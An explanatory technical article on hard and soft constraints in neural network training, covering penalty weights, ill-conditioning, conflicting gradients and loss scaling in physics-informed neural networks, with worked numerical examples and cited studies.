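# Hard and soft constraints in neural network training: balancing accuracy against constraint satisfaction

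## What are hard and soft constraints in neural network training?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the positions of a person's joints. Training means searching for values of the function's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make the outputs accurate. The people who train a network often know something about the right outputs before they look at any data, such as that a person's two forearms are equally long, or have a requirement to impose, such as that a chatbot must refuse certain requests. A constraint is this knowledge or requirement written as a condition on the network's outputs.

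Engineers can impose a constraint during training in two ways. A soft constraint adds a penalty for violating the condition to the loss, which measures prediction error. Training then reduces the total, so the network may violate the constraint slightly if doing so improves accuracy enough. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, regardless of the effect on accuracy. Soft constraints are the usual choice in deep learning, largely because they require no new training methods.

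### Loss and gradient descent

Training adjusts a neural network to lower a single number, called the loss. In the standard approach, described in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017), the engineer collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs, runs the network on every input, measures the gap between each prediction and the correct output (often as a squared distance), and averages the gaps. This average is the prediction error. Soft constraints add other terms to the loss alongside the prediction error.

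Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The procedure moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The learning rate controls the size of the steps.

Suppose the output is a pair (y₁, y₂), the data favour the values 3 and 2, and gradient descent can adjust y₁ and y₂ directly instead of through a network's parameters. The loss is (y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)². At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 13 and its gradient is (−6, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.6, 0.4), where the loss is 8.32, and further steps approach (3, 2), where it is zero. Gradient descent follows only the slope of the total loss, so when the loss is a sum of several terms, a steep term can dominate the step and a shallow one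 can have almost no effect.

### What a constraint can require

The simplest constraints are equalities. Márquez-Neila and colleagues trained a network to estimate human poses from single images, with the constraint that the left and right forearms be the same length in every predicted pose. Checking this requires only the prediction, so engineers can apply the constraint to unlabelled photographs. If all the correct answers in the data obey the constraint, a network that reproduced them perfectly would obey it on those examples too. Such an equality is therefore useful when predictions are imperfect or labels are missing.

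An inequality constraint sets a limit and allows any value on one side of it. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) mention credit decisions, where the network's predictions for two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender may differ by at most a stated amount. The constraint level is the number that a quantity must meet, in that quantity's units, and the violation is the amount by which a prediction misses it.

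Other constraints limit an average over the data. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, require a small two-class classifier to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. A classifier can meet this requirement while falling well below 70% on many inputs, for example by giving class 0 a probability of 100% on half of them and 40% on the other half. Boero and colleagues add that when there are several requirements, each can hold on average even though no group of inputs meets all of them at once. This hardly matters for a harmless statistic, but it matters a good deal when a language model is required to refuse harmful requests, so Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a minimum probability of refusal for each harmful request.

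Some constraints apply to the network itself rather than its outputs, such as a cap on the share of active parameters so that the network fits on a phone.

### The soft form and the hard form

If the two numbers measure two parts of a whole whose size is exactly 4, they must satisfy the equality constraint y₁ + y₂ = 4. The best fit to the data is (3, 2), which adds up to 5, so at least one measurement is wrong and the constraint is violated by 1.

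The soft form adds the squared violation to the error, multiplied by a penalty weight λ (lambda):

loss = (y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)² + λ(y₁+y₂−4)²

The added term is a penalty. Each constraint has its own penalty term and weight, so the objective is a weighted sum. Márquez-Neila and colleagues call the result "a compromise" between the error and the constraints. If a weight is too small, the constraint has almost no effect on training, and if it is too large, the error has almost none.

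The hard form has no λ in it:

minimise (y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)² subject to y₁ + y₂ = 4

A point that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the solution is the feasible point with the lowest error, which here is (2.5, 1.5). The measurements overshoot by 1 in total, and taking half from each removes the excess with the least squared error, because one large correction adds more squared error than two equal smaller ones with the same total. The point (3, 1) is also feasible, but its error is 1, against 0.5 for (2.5, 1.5). As Ramirez and colleagues define the problem, a point that violates the constraints is inadmissible however low its error, which rules out (3, 2).

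The reasonable compromises lie between (3, 2) and (2.5, 1.5). At (2.75, 1.75), for instance, the error is 0.125 and the squared violation is 0.25, and no other pair of numbers lowers one without raising the other. The set of all outcomes with this property is the Pareto front. In this example, it runs from zero error with a squared violation of 1 to an error of 0.5 with no violation. The feasible point (3, 1) is not on the front, because (2.5, 1.5) also satisfies the constraint and has less error.

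### Three meanings of "hard"

Authors use "hard constraint" for at least three commitments of very different strength.

The weakest is a constraint stated as a limit. Writing "subject to y₁ + y₂ = 4" next to the error to be minimized defines what counts as a solution, so anyone can check a result against it. It doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will find a solution.

A procedure can also enforce the constraint during training, for instance with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that the procedure adjusts until the constraint is met. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, call such methods "semi-hard". They object that the network has only learned to satisfy the constraint, and the solver that enforced it is typically gone once the network is in use. If each prediction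 feeds into the next, small violations can then build up into physically impossible predictions. A condition that holds on the training examples may also fail on new ones, and Boero and colleagues allow for this in their definition of success. They want the condition to hold with probability one over the data, but they count a procedure working from finitely many examples as successful if, with high probability, it returns a network that meets the condition on all but a small fraction of new inputs.

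The strongest commitment is a guarantee at prediction, where the computation itself keeps every output feasible for any input, however badly training went. For the two numbers, the network can predict only y₁ and compute y₂ as 4 − y₁. For more complex constraints, *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds a final layer that projects the raw output, replacing it with the nearest feasible point. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the output towards feasibility in repeated small corrections, which lets it handle nonlinear constraints as well. Both methods keep the correcting layer active during training. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correction added only after training also gives feasible outputs, but they may be worse than necessary. The guarantee can still be approximate. Πnet runs a finite number of iterations, so it satisfies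 equalities exactly but inequalities only up to a tolerance that shrinks with more computation.

Sources can classify the same technique differently. The survey by Spotorno and colleagues lists OptNet, a network layer that solves a small optimisation problem, among the training-only methods, while *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists it among the methods that constrain all outputs. The difference seems to depend on whether the layer stays in place after training. If it does, predictions are still guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, but if someone removes it to save time, the network has only learned to satisfy them and the guarantee is lost.

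### Two things a penalty can measure

Soft constraints have an ambiguity of their own, and several later arguments turn on it. Take again the requirement that the average probability P of class 0 be at least 70%. One possible penalty measures the violation only:

λ × max(0, 0.7 − P)²

This penalty is positive at 65% and zero at 75%, where the error alone determines the next step. Optimisation textbooks mean this kind of penalty when they discuss penalty methods. In the chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* of *Numerical Optimization* (2006), Nocedal and Wright define the penalty as a term that is positive where a point violates the constraint and zero elsewhere. The classical method minimises the penalised loss, then repeatedly raises the weight and minimises again from the previous solution until the violation is small enough.

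The other possible penalty puts the constraint function itself into the loss, with a fixed weight c:

error − c × P

Every rise in P now lowers the loss, whether P is at 65% or 75%, so the procedure keeps pushing P up after it has met the requirement. The loss also no longer includes the 70% target. Writing the term as c × (0.7 − P) restores the target but doesn't change the training, because 0.7c is a constant and its gradient is zero. In the two-number example, the corresponding term would be c(y₁ + y₂), which pushes the sum down whatever its value, whereas λ(y₁+y₂−4)² pushes it towards 4 from either side.

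Ramirez and colleagues call the second kind, which penalises the constraint function itself, fixed weighted-sum penalisation. They criticise this kind and expressly exempt classical methods that penalise the violation. A proof that no fixed weight can reach a stated limit may therefore hold for a penalty on the constraint function but fail for a penalty on the violation. The function and its violation are identical if the function is a squared mismatch whose required value is zero, because it can never fall below its limit.

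### Physics-informed neural networks

That is the situation in the most studied family of soft-constrained networks, physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced in their present form in 2019. A PINN represents the unknown solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature along a rod. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Teng and Perdikaris, 2020) gives a simple example: find a function u on the interval from 0 to 1 whose second derivative equals a known function g and whose values at the two ends are known. The network takes a position x and returns an estimate of u(x), and software differentiates the network to obtain the second derivative of that estimate. The equation term of the loss is the average squared difference between this derivative and g at points scattered over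 the interval. The boundary term is the average squared difference between the estimate and the known values at the ends. Both terms are necessary because adding any straight line to u leaves its second derivative unchanged, so the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Problems that unfold in time need a further term for the initial state. A data term, which compares the network with measurements, is unnecessary when the task is only to solve a known equation but essential when the task is to infer unknown physical parameters from measurements, according to *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026). In the first case, every term in the loss is a constraint and there is no prediction error in the ordinary sense. The loss is a weighted sum of its terms, and choosing the weights is often a matter of trial and error, according to *Lectures on AI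 for Mathematics* (2026). The trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy the equation at any given point.

### Two old complaints

In 2017, Márquez-Neila and colleagues repeated two criticisms of penalty-based losses from optimisation textbooks published in 1981 and 1987. The first is that a loss with many penalty terms converges poorly, because the optimiser is likely to shrink the constraint terms and neglect the rest. The second is that penalties for different kinds of constraint are "unlikely to be commensurate". They share no common scale, so someone has to decide how to weigh one violation against another. Constrained optimisation was supposed to fix both problems by determining the weights automatically, but in their own pose-estimation experiment the hard constraints did no better than the soft ones. The textbooks dealt with much smaller problems than training a network with millions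 of parameters, so their criticisms need testing on networks of that size. The next section covers convergence, and the one after it covers the lack of a common scale.

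## Why can a loss made of error and penalties converge slowly or stall?

A loss with many penalty terms often converges poorly, for at least two reasons. The loss may curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, so gradient descent has to take small steps to stay stable in the sharply curved directions, and these make progress slow in the flat ones. The gradients of two terms may also point in such different directions that a step that lowers one term raises the other. Gradients of very different sizes cause problems too, which the next section covers. People usually respond to a stalled run by changing the penalty weights, so it matters how much of the problem the weights cause.

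### Steep and flat directions

The penalised loss from the previous section, (y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)² + λ(y₁+y₂−4)², can be minimised by hand. The penalty lowers both numbers by the same amount t, so the minimum is at (3−t, 2−t), and setting the gradient to zero gives t = λ/(1+2λ). The sum y₁+y₂ then exceeds 4 by 1 − 2t = 1/(1+2λ). This violation shrinks as λ grows but stays above zero for any finite λ.

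Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a given direction. If y₁ rises while y₂ falls by the same amount, their sum doesn't change, so the penalty adds no curvature and the total is 2. If both rise by the same amount, the penalty adds 4λ and the total is 2 + 4λ. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is therefore 1 + 2λ. This is the reciprocal of the remaining violation, so halving the violation doubles the condition number.

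A large condition number slows gradient descent because the same learning rate applies in every direction. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 minus the learning rate times h. If the learning rate exceeds 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. The previous section's learning rate of 0.1 worked well without a penalty, but with λ = 10 the steep curvature is 42, the factor is −3.2, and gradient descent diverges.

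The table uses a learning rate of 1/(2+4λ). With this rate, one step reaches the minimum in the steep direction. The last column gives the number of steps needed to shrink the remaining distance in the flat direction to 1% of its starting value.

| Penalty weight λ | Violation at the minimum | Condition number | Learning rate | Gradient steps (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.17 | 12 |
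| 10 | 0.048 | 21 | 0.024 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 201 | 0.0025 | 920 |

The best constant learning rate roughly halves these counts but does not change how they grow.

With λ = 100, the first step from (0, 0) leads to about (2.005, 2.000), and the loss drops from 1,613 to 0.99. The sum of the two numbers has already reached its final value of 4.005, so the constraint term has settled. But the individual numbers should be about 2.5 and 1.5, and each further step closes only 1/201 of the remaining gap. The prediction error is still twice its final value and falls slowly, so someone watching the total loss could easily mistake this for convergence.

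Nayman, Aflalo and colleagues (2021) tested a ten-number version of this problem in *HardCoRe-NAS*, which presents a way to search for network designs under a strict limit on running time. The task is to find the ten numbers that add up to 1 and have the smallest sum of squares, and the solution is 0.1 for each. The same algebra gives a condition number of 1 + 10λ and a sum that falls short of 1 by 1/(1+10λ). Gradient descent on the soft form was very sensitive to λ, and it often violated the constraint or ended at a sub-optimal objective value. A Frank–Wolfe method, which satisfies the constraint at every step, reached the optimum faster. This comparison is weak evidence, because the subproblem printed in the paper for each Frank–Wolfe step is the original problem, so every step already moves toward the exact solution.

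### The quadratic penalty method

Raising the weight λ on a squared penalty generally reduces the constraint violation but worsens the conditioning of the loss. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the gradients of the error and the penalty cancel. The penalty's gradient is proportional to the violation, so it is zero at any feasible point. If the constraint reduces accuracy at all, the error's gradient is not zero at the best feasible point, so the two cannot cancel there. The minimum therefore lies slightly outside the feasible set for every finite λ. Under the usual regularity conditions, the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while the largest curvature grows in proportion to λ.

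The classical procedure of raising the penalty weight in stages helps because each stage starts close to its own minimum, but the last stage is as badly conditioned as if training had started with the final weight. The augmented Lagrangian, which a later section covers, avoids very large weights by adding a multiplier.

None of this applies if satisfying the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best fit to the data then already satisfies it, and any positive weight gives the right answer. In principle, this is true of PINNs that solve a known equation. Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Training PINNs* that the equation contains no noise, so its true solution makes every term of the loss zero. A PINN therefore should not need an enormous weight, yet PINNs train badly even on simple problems.

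### Curvature from the equation itself

Suppose a PINN's estimate differs from the true solution by a small wave, a·sin(kx), and the equation involves a second derivative. Differentiating the wave twice multiplies it by −k², and squaring the result gives a term proportional to k⁴a². The curvature of the loss with respect to the amplitude a is therefore 10,000 times larger for k = 10 than for k = 1. Applying a penalty weight to the whole equation term scales all its curvatures by the same factor, so the term remains just as badly conditioned.

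Rathore and colleagues measured the loss's curvature in networks with three hidden layers, trained for 41,000 steps on three problems that earlier work had found difficult (convection, a reaction equation and a wave equation). They estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions. The largest exceeded 10³ for the reaction problem, 10⁴ for convection and 10⁵ for the wave equation, while many were close to zero. The equation term was the worst conditioned of the loss's terms, and the team proved that an ill-conditioned differential operator produces an ill-conditioned loss.

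Slow convergence late in training matters because a PINN needs a very small loss to be useful. On the convection problem, a loss of 10⁻³ corresponded to a relative error of about 10%, and the loss had to fall to 10⁻⁵ before the error reached about 1%.

Newton's method divides the gradient along each principal direction by the curvature there. In the two-number example, one Newton step from (0, 0) reaches the minimum for any value of λ. The full Hessian of a network is usually too large to compute and invert at every step, so quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps. Rathore and colleagues used one called L-BFGS, with a memory of 100 such changes, which reduced the condition number by a factor of at least 1,000 on all three problems.

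Running L-BFGS after Adam greatly improved accuracy on two problems but barely on a third. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Its lowest relative errors were 6.0% on convection and 35% on the wave equation, and adding L-BFGS reduced them to 0.42% and 5.5%. On the reaction problem, the error fell only from 2.1% to 1.9%. L-BFGS alone was nearly as poor as Adam on the wave equation. The team attributes this to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss has no minimum, because quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS can converge to them. Even the combination stalled on the wave equation after about 40,000 steps, and a more exact second-order method then lowered the loss further.

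Curvature can slow training even when the loss has no penalty weights. Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, multiply the network's output by a fixed function that is zero on the boundary. The boundary condition then holds automatically, so the equation term is the entire loss. Gradient descent still reduces some components of the violation far more slowly than others. In their setting, the slow components are the ones that oscillate rapidly. This differs from the sine example, where the parameters were the amplitudes, because a network's parameters change some frequencies more readily than others.

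Two regularised second-order methods, Newton and Gauss–Newton, provably drive the violation of a linear second-order equation to zero in the limit of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The regulariser γ is a small positive number that limits how strongly the methods amplify flat directions. Gradient descent shrinks a component at a rate proportional to a, while the second-order methods shrink it at a rate proportional to a/(a+γ). With γ = 0.001, components with rates of 1 and 0.01 get rates of 0.999 and 0.909, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 1.1. This works for any fixed number of components, but not uniformly across the infinitely many that a solution contains. For a network of finite width, the result holds only approximately, and over a fixed number of steps.

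### Changing the optimiser and keeping the weighting rule

If curvature is the main obstacle, a better optimiser should help even if the loss weights stay fixed. Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, obtained strong results with SOAP, an optimiser that keeps an approximate curvature matrix for each layer. They left L-BFGS variants out of their main comparison because, they argued, these methods need small networks, high numerical precision and all the training points at once, which makes them impractical for hard equations.

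Their exclusion prompted von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) to run a direct test in *PINNeval*. One pipeline used SOAP to train PirateNet, a specialised architecture, at ordinary precision. The other trained a plain network of depth 5 and width 64 at double precision, first with SOAP and then with a quasi-Newton method called SSBroyden2. Both used the same rules for balancing the loss terms and choosing points. They tested nine equations with five random starts each. The table gives median errors and running times for four of the equations.

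| Equation | Error, SOAP only | Error, SOAP then quasi-Newton | Minutes, SOAP only | Minutes, SOAP then quasi-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻⁸ | 49 | 7 |
| Wave | 2.8×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁷ | 111 | 5 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic) | 4.5×10⁻² | 7.3×10⁻³ | 1,101 | 70 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor (mixing fluids) | 8.8×10⁻³ | 8.6×10⁻³ | 514 | 70 |

The two pipelines differ in architecture, precision and optimiser, so the table alone does not show which of these caused the difference in results. Von Bargen and colleagues changed them one at a time. Double precision alone gave no measurable gain. Replacing PirateNet with the plain network, still under SOAP, mostly made the error worse. Adding the quasi-Newton stage to that same plain network, at the same precision, cut the error by a factor of up to 1.7×10⁴, with the largest gain on the heat equation. The plain network could therefore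 represent a far better solution than the one SOAP found.

A stalled PINN is therefore weak evidence that its weights are wrong. An engineer who saw the plain network's error level off under SOAP on the heat equation might well have spent days adjusting penalty weights, even though the same weighting rule was compatible with an error thousands of times smaller. The experiment held the weighting rule fixed, so it does not show that weights are unimportant. A later section covers the same paper's comparison of weighting rules. On the Rayleigh–Taylor problem, the second pipeline saved time but gained almost no accuracy.

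The remedy also becomes impractical for large networks, because SSBroyden2 stores a number for every pair of parameters. A network with a million parameters would require 10¹² numbers, or eight terabytes at double precision, so the result is little help in training large vision or language models.

Some additional terms can improve the conditioning. In *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman–Kac Supervision*, Tepakbong, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a term that compares the network's output with rough estimates of the solution at a few interior points, which they obtain by averaging over simulated random paths. They prove that, with suitable weights, such a term substantially lowers the condition number, regardless of where the estimates come from.

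In the sine example, a data term that compares values directly and evenly across the interval has the same curvature for every wave, because it involves no derivatives. If the equation term's curvatures run from 1 to 10,000, adding a data term with weight 100 makes the combined curvatures run from 101 to 10,100, and the condition number falls from 10,000 to 100. The penalty in the two-number example raised the condition number because it added curvature in only one direction. However, the estimates in the data term are noisy, so a heavy weight pulls the solution towards the noise.

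### When gradients conflict

Two loss terms conflict at a given point if their gradients form an angle of more than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if the dot product of their gradients is negative. When training takes a small step against a direction d, each loss falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of d and that loss's gradient. If that dot product is negative, the loss rises.

Suppose two loss terms have gradients g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, and the angle between them is 135 degrees. Ordinary gradient descent steps against their sum, (3, 1), whose dot product is 12 with g₁ and −2 with g₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the first loss by about 0.12 and raises the second by about 0.02. The total falls by about 0.10, so someone monitoring only the total would miss the increase in the second loss.

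PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks at once, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Subtracting from g₁ its component along g₂ leaves (2, 2), which is perpendicular to g₂, and subtracting from g₂ its component along g₁ leaves (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), and its dot products with the original gradients are 8 and 1. A step with the same learning rate now lowers the first loss by about 0.08 and the second by about 0.01. The total loss falls slightly less than before.

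The new direction also equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so for two losses PCGrad is a weighted sum of the gradients with new weights at every step. In this example, multiplying the second gradient by any number between 2 and 4 would also have removed the conflict. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) repeats a common argument for methods like PCGrad, that reweighting does not directly address conflicting directions. For two terms, this is true only of weights that ignore the angle between the gradients, such as a fixed weight, which can remove the conflict at one step but fail to at the next.

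With three or more losses, removing one conflict can create another, so PCGrad reduces conflicts but doesn't guarantee that none remain. *ConFIG* (Liu, Chu and Thuerey, 2024) introduced an update for PINNs that has a positive dot product with every term's gradient. It also equalises the rate of progress across the terms, so for two losses it bisects the angle between the gradients. In the example, that gives a direction proportional to (1, 2.41), at 67.5 degrees to each gradient. The step shortens as the gradients become more opposed. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges and report better accuracy and running time than their baselines. Wang and colleagues found ConFIG somewhat sensitive to its settings and inconsistent on their own problems.

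Whether a conflict is a fault depends on whether the terms can be satisfied together. In the two-number example, the gradients of the error and the penalty point in exactly opposite directions everywhere on the Pareto front between (3, 2) and (2.5, 1.5). Both PCGrad projections are zero there, so the method stops at the first compromise it reaches, and the penalty weight no longer determines the outcome. This is a serious drawback when meeting a requirement reduces accuracy. The case for removing conflicts is stronger in a PINN, where one solution brings every term to zero and a conflict during training only lengthens the path to it.

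### What Adam does to a conflict-free direction

PCGrad and ConFIG compute a direction and pass it to an optimiser, which changes it before updating the parameters. Adam rescales each coordinate separately. If it triples the first coordinate of (2, 3) and leaves the second unchanged, the update becomes (6, 3), which conflicts with g₂ again because their dot product is −3. Momentum can also bring back the conflict because it mixes in directions from earlier steps.

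*Gradient-Update Mismatch* measures how often this happens. Its experiments start from ConFIG's directions, which never conflict, so any conflict in the final update must come from the optimiser. On three equations, with the loss split into two or three terms, plain gradient descent produced no conflicting updates. With momentum, between 51.3% and 86.3% of updates conflicted with at least one term. With Adam, between 12.8% and 64.6% did.

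The proposed fix projects the optimiser's final update onto the set of directions that conflict with no loss term, and adjusts Adam's stored averages to match. Across six equations and several ways of computing the initial direction, this reduced the mean relative error in every setting, by 11.6% to 98.2%. The median reduction was 42.2% with two loss terms and 61.9% with three. Even without another gradient method, Adam with this projection beat ordinary Adam in all ten settings, and in four it also beat every gradient method used without the projection. Correcting the optimiser's final update may therefore be enough for many PINNs.

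A projected update usually has a different direction from the original update and is shorter, and the shorter length alone might make it safer. The experiments therefore shortened the original update to the same length and compared the two from identical starting parameters. In 93.4% of comparisons, the projected update gave the better result for the term that fared worst. However, this tests only a single step, and a step that briefly raises one term may lead to better results later. The projection also adds to the training time.

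Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) describe the same weakness in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*. Two of them had previously worked on ConFIG. Their three-line addition masks parts of the optimiser's output before each parameter update, and it consistently improved on standard ConFIG.

### Conflict and curvature together

Wang and colleagues argue that better curvature information resolves conflicts without a separate projection. To measure agreement, they scale every gradient to length 1, average the results, square the length of the average, double it and subtract 1. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1. For two gradients, it is the cosine of the angle between them, or −0.71 in the example above. If all the terms' updates have the same size, the drop in the loss they can guarantee for one step is proportional to the score plus 1. At a score of −0.71, the guaranteed drop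 is therefore only 29% of what it would be for perpendicular gradients.

They apply the same score to the gradients of successive steps. Where the loss curves sharply, gradient descent needs a small learning rate. Otherwise, successive gradients point in opposing directions and the path zigzags. A Newton step doesn't depend on the curvature in this way, and SOAP approximates a Newton step under certain assumptions. But in a simplified model of a PINN at the very start of training, the gradients of the equation and boundary terms agreed or conflicted by chance, and no optimiser they studied could reliably make them agree.

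SOAP had a lower error than Adam on all ten equations tested, but took about twice as long to train. Replacing Adam with SOAP reduced the relative error from 32.4% to 3.99% for fluid in a box with a sliding lid, and from 20.4% to 3.20% for a turbulent flow. Both optimisers used a weighting rule that equalised the sizes of the gradients, so the weighting does not explain the improvement. The comparison does not isolate conflict as the cause either, because SOAP changes the effective curvature and the direction at once. SOAP also does not eliminate conflict. In the *Gradient-Update Mismatch* tests, it turned ConFIG's directions into conflicting ones in 14.4% to 57.2% of steps.

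Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint*, give a geometric reason why the two problems occur together. In the network's parameter space, the many functions that satisfy the equation but not necessarily the boundary conditions form a winding valley with steep walls and a flat floor. Training often drops into the valley quickly, but far from the solution that also satisfies the boundary conditions. The boundary gradient then points partly into the wall and the equation gradient pushes back, so training moves only slowly along the floor.

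The same thing happens in the two-number example. After the first step with λ = 100, the gradients of the error and the penalty point 135 degrees apart. They cancel in the steep direction, which leaves a small gradient in the flat direction.

In standard PINNs on a heat problem and a Poisson problem, Luo and colleagues found that the equation and boundary gradients conflicted (were at least 90 degrees apart) in 92.9% to 98.6% of training steps. Conflict was much rarer in some of the *Gradient-Update Mismatch* runs (22.8% of steps in one case with ConFIG and Adam), so its frequency depends heavily on the problem and the training method. Luo and colleagues' remedy shifts the network's output by a constant recomputed at every step, and leaves the equation term out of the loss early in training. With a plain network on the heat problem, it reached the target accuracy in about 1,600 steps instead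 of 10,100.

Luo and colleagues warn against treating agreement between gradients as a measure of success, and their results support this. On the Poisson problem with a plain network, the gradients agreed in 62.8% of steps under a rival method that penalises the largest violation, and in 52.8% under their own method. But after the same number of steps, the rival's relative error was 51% and theirs was 0.5%. The rival took about 12,600 steps on average to reach the target accuracy, compared with 3,900 for their method. The shifting constant alone raised agreement from 3.9% to 45.2%, but at least one of the five runs still missed the target accuracy. All five reached it only when training also delayed the equation term.

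## Why do the terms of such a loss lack a common scale?

Errors and penalties can lack a common scale for three reasons. They may have different physical units, such as degrees and degrees per square metre. Their gradients may differ greatly in size even when the units match. They may also measure things that people value differently, with no agreement on how much of one to give up for the other. Rescaling can remove the difference in units and reduce the difference in gradient size, but it cannot settle that trade-off.

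### Units

Suppose the two numbers in the running example are masses in kilograms that must add up to 4. A programmer measures the prediction error in kilograms but checks the total in grams, against a target of 4,000. The excess of 1 becomes 1,000, so its square is 10⁶ times larger. With λ = 1 in the code, the result depends on the unit chosen for the total.

| Unit of the total | Weight in effect | Violation at the minimum (kg) | Condition number |
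|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kilograms | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Grams | 10⁶ | 0.0000005 | 2,000,001 |

The constraint has almost no effect on the minimum of the loss when its violation is measured in tonnes. Measuring the violation in grams makes the minimum satisfy the constraint almost exactly, but gradient descent would need millions of steps to reach it.

Using grams everywhere would have avoided the problem, because both terms are squared masses and would have grown by the same factor. In most PINNs, the terms have different units, so even a consistent change of units scales them differently. For the temperature along a rod, the boundary term is in squared degrees, while the equation term contains a second derivative and is in squared degrees per metre to the fourth power. Measuring the rod in centimetres instead of metres divides the equation term by 10⁸ and leaves the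 boundary term unchanged. The weight λ between the two terms therefore has a unit, and a value such as λ = 1 is meaningless without it.

### Non-dimensionalisation

Engineers usually deal with units through non-dimensionalisation, which means dividing every variable by a typical value of the same kind, called a characteristic scale. This also brings very large and very small inputs into a manageable range. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical PINNs for Scientific Computing* (2026) gives the example of a problem that combines distances in kilometres with times in milliseconds.

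For a rod 2 m long with temperature differences of about 50 degrees, the new variables are position divided by 2 m and temperature divided by 50 degrees. The equation u″ = g keeps its form, with g multiplied by 2²/50. Every term now has no units, so measuring the rod in centimetres would give the same numbers.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, write each weight as a preference divided by a characteristic scale. The scale has the same unit as its loss term, so the units cancel, and the preference is a pure number. They prove that this is the only form that leaves the weighted sum unchanged under every change of units, provided that the weights depend only on the characteristic scales and the units of the terms can vary independently. The preferences can be any constants.

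They also rewrote two PINN problems in units spanning a factor of 10⁴. With their weights and a matching rescaling of the network's output, the relative error never exceeded 1.5%. Equal weights and adaptive weights each did worse in at least one system of units.

Someone still has to choose the characteristic scales. If a heater warms only 0.2 m of the rod, 0.2 m is as reasonable a length scale as 2 m, but choosing it makes the equation term 10,000 times smaller relative to the boundary term. For a model of spreading cells, *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026) generally recommends scaling by a characteristic density of the observed data, but uses a biological constant of 1,700 cells per square millimetre in its own experiment.

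*Inherent Failure Modes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Buoyancy-Driven Flow* (2026) tests the effect of this choice by comparing a velocity scale based on how fast heat diffuses with one based on how fast warm fluid would rise freely, while keeping the network, loss weights and random seed the same. Under the usual definitions, the squares of these two scales differ by a factor of about 700,000 for air at a Rayleigh number (a measure of how strongly buoyancy drives the flow) of 10⁶. The boundary terms for velocity and temperature both have a weight of 20, so changing the velocity scale changes their relative importance by the same factor.

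Non-dimensionalisation also leaves the terms of the loss on different scales. In *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026), it rescales the momentum equation, the incompressibility condition and the boundary conditions by three different factors, so the training procedure keeps adjusting the loss weights afterwards.

Chou, Liu and Lin (2025), in *Impact of Loss Weight and Model Complexity on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tried to set weights in advance based on each term's order of magnitude. They could not estimate some of the quantities involved, so one of their schemes takes the square root of the estimated ratio to make it less extreme. This scheme consistently beat equal weights on three heat and flow problems, but they did not identify a single best strategy.

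### Gradients of different sizes

Two loss terms can both be pure numbers and still affect training very differently. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) analysed how large this difference can become in a PINN. They take the equation u″ = g on the interval from 0 to 1 and choose g so that the true solution is sin(Cx), which oscillates faster for larger C. They assume that the network is already close to the solution, with an output equal to sin(Cx) multiplied by a smooth function that stays within a small ε of 1.

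The gradient of a squared mismatch is twice the mismatch times the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. At the two ends of the interval, the mismatch is at most ε because sin(Cx) never exceeds 1, so the bound on the boundary term's gradient doesn't depend on C. The equation term compares second derivatives, and differentiating sin(Cx) twice produces a factor of C². This factor appears in both the mismatch and the rate of change with the parameters, so the bound on the equation term's gradient grows as C⁴, or 10,000-fold when C rises from 1 to 10.

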